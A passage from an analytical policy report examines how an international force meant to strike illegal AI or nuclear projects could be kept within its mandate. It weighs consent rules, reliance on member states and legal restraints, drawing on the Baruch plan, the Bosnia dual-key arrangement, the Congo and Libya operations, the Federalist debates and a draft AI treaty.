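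In October Baruch said the United States would refuse to sign any atomic agreement that included the veto, according to Papers Past's *United States' Stand*. On 30 December the commission adopted its first report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Kihss (1946) wrote in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the Soviet delegate thought the report violated the UN Charter and would probably oppose it in the Security Council.

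The vote helps to explain the Soviet position. Moscow could expect most of the other parties to side with Washington on most questions, so it saw majority rule as almost equivalent to requiring only American consent. It also had a secret bomb programme to protect. Under a consent rule without vetoes, a state in a permanent minority has to trust the majority, and the states that most need restraining are often in such a minority.

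A narrower change might have been easier to accept. A Mexican amendment in the same commission's records (United Nations, 1946) would have barred any government from using a veto to obstruct "the course of control or inspection". Designers could adopt this clause alone and still let governments veto strikes. Inspectors could then at least establish the facts while governments argued about what to do.

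### Ways round a blocked key

After the Soviet delegate returned to the Security Council in August 1950, the Soviet veto kept the Council from acting on Korea. The United States and its allies took the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950) allows the Assembly to recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. The Assembly can meet within 24 hours if any seven Council members or a majority of all UN members request it. The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that the resolution passed by 52 votes to 5, with one abstention.

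The resolution has two weaknesses as a way to authorise strikes on hidden sites. It mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a laboratory that nobody has used yet may be only a threat to the peace. The Assembly can also only make recommendations, which may be enough for states that already have bombers and want political support for using them, but would not unlock a weapon that needs the Council's codes.

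States that support a way around someone else's veto may later find it used against them. Britain and France voted for the Uniting for Peace resolution in 1950. In 1956 they invaded Egypt and vetoed the Security Council's attempts to stop them, and the Council used the resolution's procedure to call the General Assembly's first emergency session. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire.

Another way around a consent requirement is to act through an organisation in which the objector has no veto. When Western states created NATO in 1949, they based it on the Charter's right of self-defence so that the Soviet Union could not veto its actions. *NATO and the United Nations During UNPROFOR*, by Boulden, quotes a group of analysts at the time who said it worked "inside the Charter but outside the veto". Fifty years later NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation, which Russia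 would have vetoed. Whether that intervention was right is still in dispute, but a veto in the Council could not prevent it because NATO's members owned the aircraft.

### Two keys over Bosnia

The best test of a consent rule for air strikes comes from the war in Bosnia. In August 1993 NATO agreed to threaten strikes against forces besieging Sarajevo and other areas. The United States had pressed for this but had no troops on the ground, while its allies had soldiers in the UN force there and feared that the Bosnian Serbs would retaliate against them. As a compromise, both the UN and NATO had to approve any strike. NATO (1994) confirmed that this "dual-key" system covered both the choice of targets and the decision to strike.

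The allies' fears were well founded. Boulden records that the Serbs detained 155 UN soldiers after NATO aircraft attacked Serb positions near the town of Goražde in April 1994. After further strikes that November, the Serbs took about 400 hostages. Yasushi Akashi, the UN's special envoy, turned down several requests for strikes. A United Nations report traces this caution to the start of the policy, when officials and the governments behind it agreed that strikes would gravely endanger UN personnel and relief convoys.

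In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a UN-declared safe area, and murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys. Twenty years later, former officials from many of the governments and organisations involved met in The Hague and agreed that the cumbersome dual-key system had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015). The report also cites Milan Gvero, an aide to the Serb commander, who told the Bosnian Serb assembly that his side decided to take the town once they judged that the international community "would not react immediately". A slow consent rule can therefore weaken deterrence before anyone requests a strike.

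The keys were not the only problem. The governments concerned had not agreed on a strategy for ending the war, and few would send enough troops to defend the safe areas. Even with one key instead of two, NATO would still have been divided between members with soldiers in Bosnia and members without.

After Srebrenica the UN and NATO kept the dual key, but the UN Secretary-General moved the UN's decision on air strikes from his civilian envoy to its military commander, a French general. On 28 August a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market killed 37 people. The UN side asked for air strikes, the NATO commander agreed, and a large bombing campaign began two days after the attack. But Boulden points out that the UN commanders who now held the key came from NATO countries. The two key holders probably agreed so quickly largely because they had become more alike, which also made them less of a check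 on each other.

### What the keys don't cover

Requiring several parties' consent can stop a strike, but it doesn't stop the parties from threatening one. Suppose a strike needs the consent of three of five parties. If three of them privately threaten to strike a government's facilities unless it cancels a port contract, the government knows they have enough votes to carry out the threat, and they may never need to hold a vote.

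The rule does weaken threats by a single holder, who would need two of the other four to agree. If each agrees with probability 0.2, the chance that at least two will is only 18%. A strike that would inflict a loss of 30 on the target then carries an expected loss of about 5.4, so the target would refuse a demand that meant losing 10. If three holders were united, refusing would mean losing the full 30.

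A holder can also benefit from refusing consent. Under unanimity, any one of the five could promise to block all strikes on a country in return for a naval base there, just as a state with a veto over the rules in AI chips could demand concessions for its signature. The country might be hiding a laboratory, or it might only be afraid of the force. A three-of-five rule makes such deals harder, because it takes three refusals to guarantee protection. Unanimity therefore protects best against improper strikes, but it also lets every holder trade its veto for favors.

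The protection a consent rule gives also depends on who can change it. If three of the five holders can amend a unanimity rule, it protects other countries no better than a three-of-five rule, because those three can amend it and then strike. The UN's veto has lasted since 1945 partly because any amendment to the Charter needs the agreement of all five permanent members. The Bosnian arrangement was much easier to alter. The Secretary-General moved the UN's key from one official to another on his own authority, without needing to change the rule that both organisations had to consent.

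Requiring two keys also controls only the launch, not the preparations for it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Britain's Bomber Command, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 Thor missiles brought to 15 minutes' readiness. Twigge and Scott find that he apparently did this without consulting the Americans, although they would have known about it. He had the authority, since the agreement with Washington covered only the missiles' launch. But in the same crisis the Americans treated the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign of Moscow's intentions. One key-holder could therefore send an alarming signal that seemed to come from both.

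An enforcement force would have the same difficulty. Its commander might move bombers closer to a country, or fly them along its borders, without any party's consent. A treaty could require consent for these steps too, but then the force would need permission for much of its ordinary training.

The party that physically has the weapons keeps some advantage whatever the consent rule. The other parties can refuse to approve a strike, but they can't easily take the weapons away. If the rule is only a promise, a state that owns its bombers can send them without consent and argue about the law later. Locks make this harder for specialised weapons, but they would do little if the state also had plenty of unlocked ordinary bombs.

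### When several keys are enough

Keys give the most protection when the holders want different things. Suppose two holders belong to one alliance, two belong to a rival alliance, and the fifth is neutral. The first alliance wants to bomb a port used by the second. Under a three-of-five rule, it needs only the neutral holder to agree, which happens with probability 0.2. If the rule also requires at least one key from each alliance, the first alliance almost certainly can't get approval. So designers should care more about whose keys a strike needs than about how many. The United States and China, which would share a council under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, are an obvious pair of required holders, because neither would readily agree to let the other bomb its allies.

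Rivals can still make deals in which each lets the other strike a country it cares little about. The countries most at risk would be those that matter to neither. Rivalry also has the drawback Attlee described, since the second alliance would probably refuse a justified strike on one of its own members.

Changing the consent rule must also be harder than getting consent under it, and the parties need time to decide. How much time they have depends on the violation. An underground enrichment plant takes years to build, so a few weeks of argument would rarely matter. But action may be needed within days if the owner is about to move enriched uranium or AI chips to an unknown place, or if a dangerous training run is nearly finished.

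Musto describes a plan by Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, to let the General Assembly decide whether states could use nuclear weapons against an aggressor. In 1956 Lodge suggested giving the Assembly about three days, because he thought less time would not allow proper consideration and more would be like Nero fiddling while Rome burned.

The effect of such a deadline depends on whether silence counts as refusal or consent. Suppose each of the five holders has an 80% chance of reaching a decision within three days. If silence counts as refusal, a three-of-five rule lets through 86% of justified strikes, down from 99.1%. A unanimity rule lets through only 19%, down from 59%, which would make the force nearly useless in an emergency. If silence counts as consent, three-of-five lets through 99.5% of justified strikes, but also 25% of unjustified ones. A faction that wanted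 an improper strike would then have a reason to request it when the other holders were unlikely to respond in time.

The parties could save time by agreeing in advance. In July 1995, after Srebrenica fell, NATO decided that it would respond to Bosnian Serb preparations that directly threatened Goražde, without waiting for an attack. That decision concerned a known town and a known enemy, but advance consent to strikes on hidden laboratories would have to cover a whole class of sites, and someone else would decide later which sites belonged to it. Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they give lower-level commanders authority over nuclear weapons early in a crisis. The danger is smaller with conventional penetrators, but handing over the decision also removes the check that the parties' joint consent was meant to provide.

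The holders would do better to start voting earlier, when inspectors first become suspicious and there may still be months to spare. They could examine the evidence then and approve a strike on one named site, to be carried out only if its owner takes a specified step, such as moving material out. The approval could lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it. This would make a decision within days much more realistic under a rule that requires three of the five keys, including at least one from each rival side.

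Requiring several parties' consent would probably stop the force from acting against a site that nobody suspects until the last week, or against one protected by a party whose consent is needed. Any government that was frightened enough and had its own bombers would then have to decide whether to act without the force.

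## Would relying on member states for troops, money and equipment keep it to its mandate?

Under any consent rule, the party that holds the weapons has an advantage over parties that hold only votes. Some designers would therefore leave the weapons with member states. The international body would own almost nothing and would have to borrow troops, money and equipment for each operation, so a member that thought a strike was improper could refuse to lend them. A general who tried to seize such a force would gain little beyond its headquarters.

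Relying on member states could help against mandate drift as well as capture. A council that voted to reinterpret its mandate would still need members to supply equipment such as tanker aircraft.

Early supporters of an international force saw dependence on governments as a defect. Lopez-Claros and colleagues describe a French-led committee that wanted the League of Nations to have its own army, with national contingents only as a second choice. When France revived the idea in 1932, Albert Einstein welcomed it but objected to units "dependent on their own governments". He thought a force under an international authority could be effective only if its officers and men were international too. People who now want a dependent force agree that governments could hold it back, but they see that as an advantage.

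### The troops promised in 1945

Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members undertook to provide the Security Council with armed forces, assistance and facilities, including rights of passage, whenever it called for them. Each state would first sign an agreement with the Council fixing the numbers and types of its forces, their readiness and their general location, but no state has ever signed one.

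The military chiefs of the five permanent members tried to settle the general terms and reported in April 1947. The Americans wanted a large force, to which each great power would contribute whatever it had most of. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute equally, which would have limited the force to what the weakest could supply. The Americans estimated that the Council needed 3,800 aircraft, while the Soviet Union estimated 1,200. The talks soon stalled, and by 1956 the State Department regarded Article 43 as a "dead letter", according to Musto. Its officials also expected many governments to be reluctant to earmark forces before they knew who the aggressor would be.

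Relying on member states kept the international force from exceeding its mandate because the force was never formed. But the UN Security Council still authorised wars. In Korea and Iraq it asked states to use their own forces, and the largest contributor took command.

### Who could stop the Congo operation?

The UN's operation in the Congo is a better test, because it relied on troops lent by member states and several of those states fell out with it. The Security Council sent the force in July 1960, after the newly independent country's army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened and the province of Katanga had declared independence. That September the army chief, Joseph Mobutu, pushed aside the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. Governments that supported Lumumba thought the UN had done too little to protect him.

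Six of the states contributing troops, Yugoslavia, Ceylon, the United Arab Republic (mainly Egypt), Indonesia, Morocco and Guinea, decided to pull out that winter, according to Omniatlas (1961). A London newspaper report, reprinted in Papers Past's *U.N. Force Reduced*, predicted that the force might disintegrate. It said that Egypt's president had ordered a battalion of 520 paratroopers to leave the UN's command but stay in the Congo, where they were expected to serve under a Lumumba supporter. Egypt brought them home in the end, but a contingent that still takes orders from its own government might change sides.

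The force did not disintegrate. India sent a brigade, and UN Peacekeeping puts the force's peak strength at 19,828 in July 1961, about seven months after the newspaper's prediction. By then the Council had authorised the troops to use force as a last resort to prevent civil war, and later that year they were fighting in Katanga. The dissenting governments had withdrawn their soldiers without stopping the operation, and the remaining troops came from countries more willing to continue.

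Other governments tried withholding money. The Congo operation cost around $10 million a month, more than the UN's regular budget. France and the Soviet Union were among the states that refused to pay their shares of the UN's operations in Suez and the Congo, according to EBSCO's *Crisis in U.N. Financing Emerges Over Peacekeeping Expenses*. Part of the legal argument for refusing was that only the Security Council could arrange to pay for such operations, through agreements under Article 43.

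The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which the Charter obliges all members to share. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the Court answered yes, by nine votes to five. It held that neither operation was enforcement action against a state, so Article 43 did not apply. It added that the Security Council was not "impotent in the face of an emergency situation" without Article 43 agreements.

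Under the opinion, the UN is also presumed to have the power to take any action that seems appropriate to one of its purposes. The Charter contains no procedure for testing whether UN bodies have acted validly, so each body must, at least at first, judge its own jurisdiction. An enforcement council with the same powers could widen its force's task and charge part of the cost to governments that had objected.

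In practice the UN could not make members pay. The Charter says that a member two years behind with its payments loses its vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly spent its 1964 session avoiding formal votes so that it would not have to apply the rule. In the summer of 1965, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* advised giving up the attempt to enforce it. The United States would then no longer feel bound to pay for major UN activities that it opposed. Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, had already seen a possible "silver lining" in leaving the rule unenforced, since the United States might also want to refuse to pay one day.

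The great powers therefore did keep a financial check on the UN despite the court's decision, but it worked slowly. The UN raised money by selling bonds, about half of them to the United States, and its troops ended Katanga's secession in January 1963. They left the Congo in June 1964, partly because the money was running out. A strike on a laboratory takes one night, so a government might withhold its share of the cost only after the laboratory had been destroyed.

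### German crews and American tankers

Withdrawing people or aircraft can work faster, if nobody else can replace them. Germany abstained when the Security Council authorised the use of force in Libya in March 2011. It then withdrew its crews from NATO's AWACS aircraft, flying radar stations that the allies own jointly and operate with mixed crews. Germans made up roughly a third of these crews, and the aircraft's main base is in Germany. Designers of a dependent force expect members to do something close to this when they disagree with a mission.

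Other allies filled the gap. Even Germany helped indirectly by agreeing to send up to 300 people to support AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which freed other countries' crews. Norway, whose six fighters had dropped nearly 600 bombs, brought them home at the start of August. The campaign continued until the end of October.

The United States was much harder to replace. It withdrew most of its strike aircraft in early April and left most of the bombing to its allies, but it kept providing support such as refuelling and surveillance. Ivo Daalder and James Stavridis, then the American ambassador to NATO and NATO's military commander, wrote in *NATO's Victory in Libya* (2012) that the United States provided three-quarters of the refuelling aircraft and three-quarters of the surveillance data. Only 11 weeks into the campaign, the American defence secretary complained that many allies were running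 short of munitions and needed the United States to make up the difference.

The United States could probably have stopped the Libya campaign by recalling its tanker aircraft, but it chose not to when the aim shifted from protecting civilians to defeating Gaddafi. Germany objected to the mission but could not stop it.

Whether a state can stop a strike by withdrawing depends on how much of the equipment it supplies. Suppose a strike needs 70 tankers, and State A owns 80 while four smaller states own five each. Even if all four small states refuse, A's 80 are enough. If A refuses, the other states have only 20 and the strike can't go ahead. A can therefore block the international body's strike, and it also has enough tankers to carry out the strike on its own.

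The result would be different if five states had 20 tankers each and a strike needed 85. Any one of them could then block the strike, and none could act alone. But real tanker fleets are much more like the first case. The United States has several hundred tankers, while its European allies have a few dozen between them. To reach the second case, designers would have to persuade the Americans to give up most of their fleet.

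Smaller states control some things that larger ones need, including airspace and bases. In April 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their territory on the way from Britain to Libya. The bombers flew around, adding about 1,300 miles each way, and attacked anyway. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the United States invaded from the south. Each refusal made the operation harder, and an attacker with fewer tankers or no other route might have had to give up.

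### Three countries with a veto

Stassen's 1956 plan for a UN nuclear force left contributors firmly in control, since each of the three nuclear powers would keep its squadron at home and could veto its use. Stassen also assured Eisenhower that the United States would remain free to use the rest of its nuclear arsenal as it liked.

These vetoes did not protect countries without a squadron. The United States could threaten one of them with its own bombers whether or not the UN approved, and approval would have given it a better excuse. The State Department's fear of a "club held over less powerful states" was therefore reasonable, even though each squadron would have been small and firmly under its owner's control.

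Its officials also expected some states to see the plan as an attempt to get the UN's "moral sanction" for using atomic weapons. That suspicion had some basis. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador whose related proposal had revived Stassen's interest, complained that Soviet propaganda had given the bomb "a bad name". He thought his own plan would make it "easier" for the United States to use nuclear weapons when necessary. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, liked Stassen's plan because it seemed to condone using nuclear weapons against local aggression.

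Stassen hoped that a share in a UN force would reduce resentment among countries without the bomb. He admitted that the plan might be "largely symbolic", but a symbolic plan can still change what a government feels free to do with weapons it already has.

### Article XII

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty of November 2025 goes further than Stassen by giving its international body no striking units. Article XII instead authorises member states to take Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in violation of its rules, a member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military action. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

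The article sets several sensible limits. A state may not use an action as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or resources, or wider military aims. It must publish the action's purpose, the activities and assets targeted, and the conditions under which it will stop. An Executive Council, which begins with only the United States and China as members, reviews every action afterwards.

| Question under Article XII | Who can answer it |
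|---|---|
| Is the evidence credible? | The striking state, before it acts |
| Is this an emergency that justifies skipping sanctions and diplomacy? | The striking state |
| When is it safe to publish the statement? | The striking state |
| Has the threat ended? | The coalition, or the striking state |
| Was the action necessary, proportionate and properly targeted? | The Executive Council, afterwards |

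The trigger is also fairly broad. The draft treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits as aimed at superintelligence, whatever its owner says. The limit is low enough that many models close to the frontier in 2025 exceeded it. A state that withdraws from the treaty can still be attacked if it seems to be pursuing superintelligence.

If the United States bombed a data centre in a small country and claimed that it was hosting an illegal training run, the small country could complain that the United States had misused Article XII. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and the small country could then ask the Executive Council to judge the matter. But the Council decides by consensus, and the draft does not require an accused member to stand aside. A finding against the United States or China would therefore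 apparently need that country's own agreement.

Adding members to the Council would not fix this. With ten members, a finding against any of them would still need the agreement of the offender and of nine others who might be its allies. The Council could act more easily against a state that carried out a strike but had no seat or allies on the Council. It could demand extra monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against that state.

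Members outside the Council could not cut off funding, because the Council's members pay for the coalition's regular budget and Article XII does not require a striking state to seek funding from others for its bombers. Members also promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions over actions that meet the article's requirements. A government that thinks an action failed to meet them could still impose sanctions, but only on its own judgement, without a finding from the Council.

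The drafters argue that deterrence is essential to the ban, and that spelling out the rules for force makes the threat clearer and leaves room for limits. They also point out that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its own security. This is a fair defence. The published list of targets may be the most useful limit, because other governments could compare it with what the bombs hit. After the 1998 bombing of Iraq, outsiders had to work out the mission's real aims from the targets.

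China and the United States might also restrain each other outside the Council by threatening each other's trade or allies, or ultimately by threatening war. They can already do this, and it would do little to help a country that neither was willing to defend.

### Madison's half a million militiamen

James Madison defended a version of relying on the members in *Federalist No. 46*, one of the essays he and two colleagues wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the American Constitution. Critics feared that the new federal government would use its army to crush the states. Madison replied that the country could support a regular army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men. The state militias would oppose it with nearly half a million armed citizens, between 17 and 20 for every soldier, led by officers from among themselves.

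Madison's safeguard is stronger than a right to recall a contingent, because a state that recalls its troops only removes its own part of the force, while Madison's states could have fought the federal army.

The arrangement worked in the early United States only because no state was strong enough to dominate the others and because an army would have had to march into the states and hold territory where a large militia could resist. Virginia, the largest state, had about a fifth of the population. By contrast, the United States alone accounted for about 37% of the world's military spending in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and a militia cannot fight a stealth bomber.

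The Constitution Madison defended let the federal government raise its own taxes and troops, while the states kept enough strength to resist it. Under the earlier Articles of Confederation, Congress had to ask the states for soldiers and money and often received too little of both.

That strength did not last. The militias became the National Guard, and the federal government came to pay for most of their equipment and training. In the mid-1980s some governors refused to let their Guard units train in Central America, where they opposed American policy. Congress responded with a law barring governors from blocking training abroad over its location or purpose. Minnesota's governor sued, and in 1990 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. A contributor may therefore lose its right to refuse once someone else pays for its units.

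Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gives the most developed modern theory of such arrangements in *Bounding Power* (2007). Deudney argues that people need protection from both violent disorder when nobody governs and oppression when a ruler has no check. Republics avoid both through mutual restraint, in which each part of the system can stop the others from dominating. Deudney's main example of this working among states is the United States before the Civil War. As weapons become more destructive, the restraints have to cover a larger area, and with nuclear weapons they have to cover the world. Deudney proposes that states restrain one another's arsenals through far-reaching arms control, without creating a world state to hold the weapons.

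By this standard, the members have to restrain one another, even if the centre is weak. The MIRI draft does this quite well for AI. For example, inspectors from both the United States and China must approve any training run above a certain size. It also mentions that the two countries could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's clusters if the other left the agreement. But the draft puts no comparable restraint on bombers, so the two countries would face almost no limits on what they could destroy.

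Relying on member states can keep an international body from becoming a new military power, and it makes the body much less worth capturing. But the largest contributors keep the general ability to destroy things, which they had before anyone signed the treaty, and this greatly weakens the case for a dependent force. A small country worried about American or Chinese bombers would get little reassurance from the council's lack of power.

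### What a licence adds

A treaty that only licenses states to use weapons they already own can still add to their power, because permission can bring political and financial support. In a 2004 study, the political scientists Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found that when the Security Council supported an American use of force, the president's approval rating rose by as much as nine points more than it otherwise would have. The United States had the Council's authorisation for the 1991 Gulf War, and its allies paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost. It had no comparable mandate in 2003 and paid for most of the Iraq war itself. The mandate was not the only difference, since in 1991 Iraq had just invaded a neighbour and threatened the oil supplies of countries that could afford to help.

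Permission to use force also comes with rules, which can give a force more reason to avoid some strikes. During the Korean War, State Department planners thought UN approval would be "helpful" if the United States used nuclear weapons, but worried that this approval might bring restrictions on later military action.

Whether a licence encourages improper strikes depends on how easily a state can pass them off as lawful. Suppose a government would gain 20 by destroying a rival's port facilities. It would lose 8 by carrying out the attack and, without a treaty, another 15 through sanctions and damaged alliances. The total loss of 23 would exceed the gain, which is enough to deter it.

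Suppose a treaty allows strikes on illegal AI projects, and the government claims there was one at the port. If others accept the claim, the government loses only 3 through their disapproval, for a total loss of 11. If they reject it, they punish the broken promise as well as the attack, and the government loses 20, for a total of 28. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average loss is 28 − 17*p*, and the government gains from the strike when *p* is above about 47%. A licence with clear limits and an independent reviewer could keep *p* well below that. A review that the striking state can block makes it harder for others to reject a weak excuse.

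The MIRI draft would also require its technical body to give the two strongest members, the United States and China, everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The purpose is verification, because neither country would trust a summary that the other might have influenced. But the same information would help both countries with the first steps of the strike chain, since it would include inspectors' findings from facilities all over the world, some of which they might otherwise have spent years studying from outside.

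Most of those facilities would be lawful, and many would belong to countries that had opened them to show they had nothing to hide. The coalition could withhold building plans and details of air defences from military planners until it found a violation. But the two countries probably wouldn't accept someone else holding back information about a danger they believed could kill everyone.

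## Can a force that is general in capability be governed instead?

The four limits try to reduce what a strike-anywhere force can do, or to require it to get permission first. Another reply accepts that the force could destroy almost anything fixed but denies that this matters. Police officers can break down any door in their city, and most armies could quickly overthrow their own government, yet many countries have kept both under law for generations.

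In November 1762 four royal messengers broke into the London house of John Entick, a writer whom the British government suspected of sedition, and spent four hours going through his papers. They had a warrant from a secretary of state. Entick sued, a jury set his damages at £300, and in 1765 the court ruled that the minister had no power to issue such a warrant. Officials were still physically able to break into a house after the ruling, but they had reason to expect trouble if they did so unlawfully.

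A force can be general in capability and still obey rules, as police and soldiers can. The analogy extends to a force that can reach every country only if whatever keeps police and soldiers obedient would also work on that force.

### Hamilton and Brutus

Americans argued about almost the same problem when they debated their Constitution. In *Federalist No. 23*, written in December 1787, Alexander Hamilton argued that nobody can foresee every danger to a nation or the means it will need. He concluded that defence powers should have no limits fixed in advance unless someone could show that the dangers were limited. Safety, he argued, had to come from the internal structure of the government holding those powers.

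This is close to the reasoning behind the sizing rule, by which a force must be able to destroy the hardest site anyone might build. But Hamilton added a condition that supporters of a strike force should also accept. If no structure could make such powers safe, he thought Americans should give up on a single union and form separate confederacies, because he considered it absurd to make a government responsible for defence and then refuse it the means.

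A New York opponent of the Constitution, writing as Brutus, quoted Hamilton's argument in *Brutus 7* and answered that a country can estimate what it needs against its probable enemies. The United States had no powerful neighbour, and a European attacker would have to ship an army across the Atlantic at great expense. Congress had already made a similar estimate for the national debt in 1783, when it calculated that it needed $1.5 million a year, on top of an import duty, to pay the interest and slowly reduce the debt. According to Brutus, the sum turned out to be generous.

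For a strike-anywhere force, Hamilton's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. A violator chooses a site after looking at the force, so a careful estimate of the force needed would only help the violator decide how deep to dig. The ocean that protected Americans would also be an obstacle for the force to cross.

*Brutus 9* makes a better argument, that a good purpose does not justify every power that might serve it. The Constitution itself forbade Congress to pass a law declaring a named person guilty of a crime, because legislatures generally do harm with that power. A treaty could similarly forbid the force to bomb dams or parliaments, whatever the evidence of a violation there. But violators might then build facilities under dams, so each absolute prohibition would give them somewhere to hide.

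*Brutus 10* also distinguishes the two dangers this report calls misuse and capture. Rulers might use an army to keep powers they had usurped, or the army might overthrow the rulers. Brutus thought the danger of overthrow at least as great, and pointed out that Rome had lawfully appointed Julius Caesar to his command. The United States had faced a similar danger in 1783, when an anonymous writer urged unpaid American officers to keep their weapons until they got justice. Brutus credited the character of George Washington and other officers with averting it, and doubted that Americans would always be so lucky.

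Brutus proposed a clause that would allow peacetime troops only to guard arsenals and necessary frontier posts, or to prepare for a threatened invasion. Raising any troops in peacetime would require the approval of two-thirds of the legislature. Limiting a force by its purpose works quite well for a frontier garrison, because sixty men in a fort on the Ohio River can't march on New York. Seven penetrators that can destroy a laboratory aren't limited in this way, because they can also be used against other facilities.

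Brutus would have dropped the objection to standing armies if Congress had kept the existing rule, under which nine of the thirteen states had to agree and the states raised the troops. That rule both required the members' consent and relied on them for troops. Like Madison's militias, it worked only while no single state could overpower the rest.

### Strong enough to protect, strong enough to take

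Economists know a version of this problem from the history of property. People will not lend or invest much unless someone can enforce promises, and in practice that has to be a government. But a government strong enough to enforce property rights can also take the property, as a Hoover Institution essay points out.

Barry Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argues that markets need a government that can credibly commit to respecting rights, and that federalism helped make this commitment credible in England and the United States. His 1997 article, *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, argues that for a ruler to respect limits on his power, citizens, including those he has not yet harmed, must be ready to act together against him if he breaks them.

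Suppose the controllers of a strike force demand a port contract that would leave country B 3 units worse off. B can't resist alone, but the controllers will back down if country A helps, which would leave A 1 unit worse off. A gains nothing from this today, so it will help only if it fears being next. Let *q* be the chance that A will face the same demand later, and suppose that helping B now would prevent it. Helping then spares A an average loss of 3*q*, so it is worthwhile if *q* is above one in three. A small country might put *q* at 50%, but a great power with a seat on the council might put it close to zero and so have little reason to help, even though its help would matter most.

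A ruler who angers citizens still needs their taxes and labour. A strike force needs almost nothing from a country it bombs, so even united resistance by its potential victims might not hurt it. To restrain it, they would need some control over what it depends on, such as money, bases or spare parts.

Still, power and control can grow together. The economist Daron Acemoglu calls some states "consensually-strong" and suggests that rich democracies are examples, because they collect high taxes even though society has considerable control over the government. Citizens can accept a strong state more easily if they can remove the people who run it, but most countries within reach of a strike force could not remove its council.

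Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, asks how armed forces can be strong enough to do anything civilians ask and obedient enough to do only what civilians authorise. Feaver discusses two classic answers. Samuel Huntington thought officers would stay out of politics if civilians let them run their own profession. Morris Janowitz relied more on soldiers remaining part of the society they serve. An international force could copy much of Huntington's answer by setting up academies, promotion boards and a code of conduct. Janowitz's answer is harder to copy because the force's soldiers may have no society to belong to. Even troops occupying a foreign country usually think of somewhere else as home, as *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* notes, but career soldiers in a world force might have no home outside it.

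*Right or Wrong?* (Feaver, 2025) returns to the subject after another thirty years of American experience and puts more weight on norms than before, above all the norm that civilians have "the right to be wrong". Soldiers who accept it will not stage a coup, but they will also carry out a lawful order they think is foolish. In a democracy, the voters suffer from many of the government's mistakes and can vote it out. If the council of a strike force bombs the wrong country, the people who suffer most may have had almost no say in choosing the council.

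### What restrains a national force?

Courts can stop a government when others are willing to back them. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the American steel mills to prevent a steelworkers' strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he returned them the same day. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Truman had to deal with Congress, the press, and officials who would probably have obeyed the judges. A world court would have much less support, unless its judges held one of the keys to the weapons. Damages awarded after an attack, like Entick's £300, could not undo the deaths it caused.

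Elections protect people who have enough votes. Even if everyone on Earth could vote for the council, a country with 1% of the world's population would have 1% of the votes. Most voters might never hear about a threat to that country's port, and some might benefit from the contract.

The US Constitution also restrains the army by forbidding Congress to fund it for more than two years at a time. Last Best Hope of Earth's *Constitution Sunday* (2023) questions whether this would have satisfied Brutus, since Congress can keep an army permanently by renewing its funding. England's Parliament went further after 1689 by passing Mutiny Acts, which gave officers the legal power to punish desertion and mutiny in peacetime, usually for only a year at a time. A treaty could make a strike force's authority lapse in the same way. Its commanders would then have to keep its funders reasonably satisfied,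 though a force with full stocks could carry out many strikes in two years. Somebody would also have to disarm the force if it kept operating after its authority lapsed.

Rival services give some protection against a coup, but none against a lawful order to both of them.

Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and wanted Alpha, a special unit of the KGB, to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* observes that military history is full of units that stopped responding without openly rebelling, so their commanders lost power even though the chain of command was intact.

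Alpha's officers knew the building and could see the crowd around it. A bomber crew sent to strike a mountain has a set of coordinates, and from the air the entrance to a laboratory may look like the entrance to a shelter. Crews could make an informed decision to refuse only if they saw the evidence about the target, which the force would have reasons to keep secret.

Other states provide the last restraint. A national army that seizes its own capital still faces foreign armies, and the people it persecutes can try to leave. John Wilkes, a politician and journalist who was another target of British warrants in the 1760s, escaped to Paris and later returned to Parliament. A force that could defeat any state would leave its opponents no such refuge.

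In the *Foreword* to a 1963 collection of essays on international forces, its editor, Lincoln Bloomfield, wrote that the American disarmament plan's world authority, with a force that no state could challenge, was limited world government under another name. He suspected that the plan's sponsors had not fully understood this. If a force stayed away from nuclear powers, they would still be its equals, but they would mostly protect themselves and their allies.

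### Can there be police without a community?

Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist scholar of international politics, set two tests for a police force in *The Political Conditions for an International Police Force* (1963). The force must be reliable, meaning it is loyal to the political authorities and shares their ideas of law and justice. It must also be effective, meaning it has enough power over the people likely to break the law.

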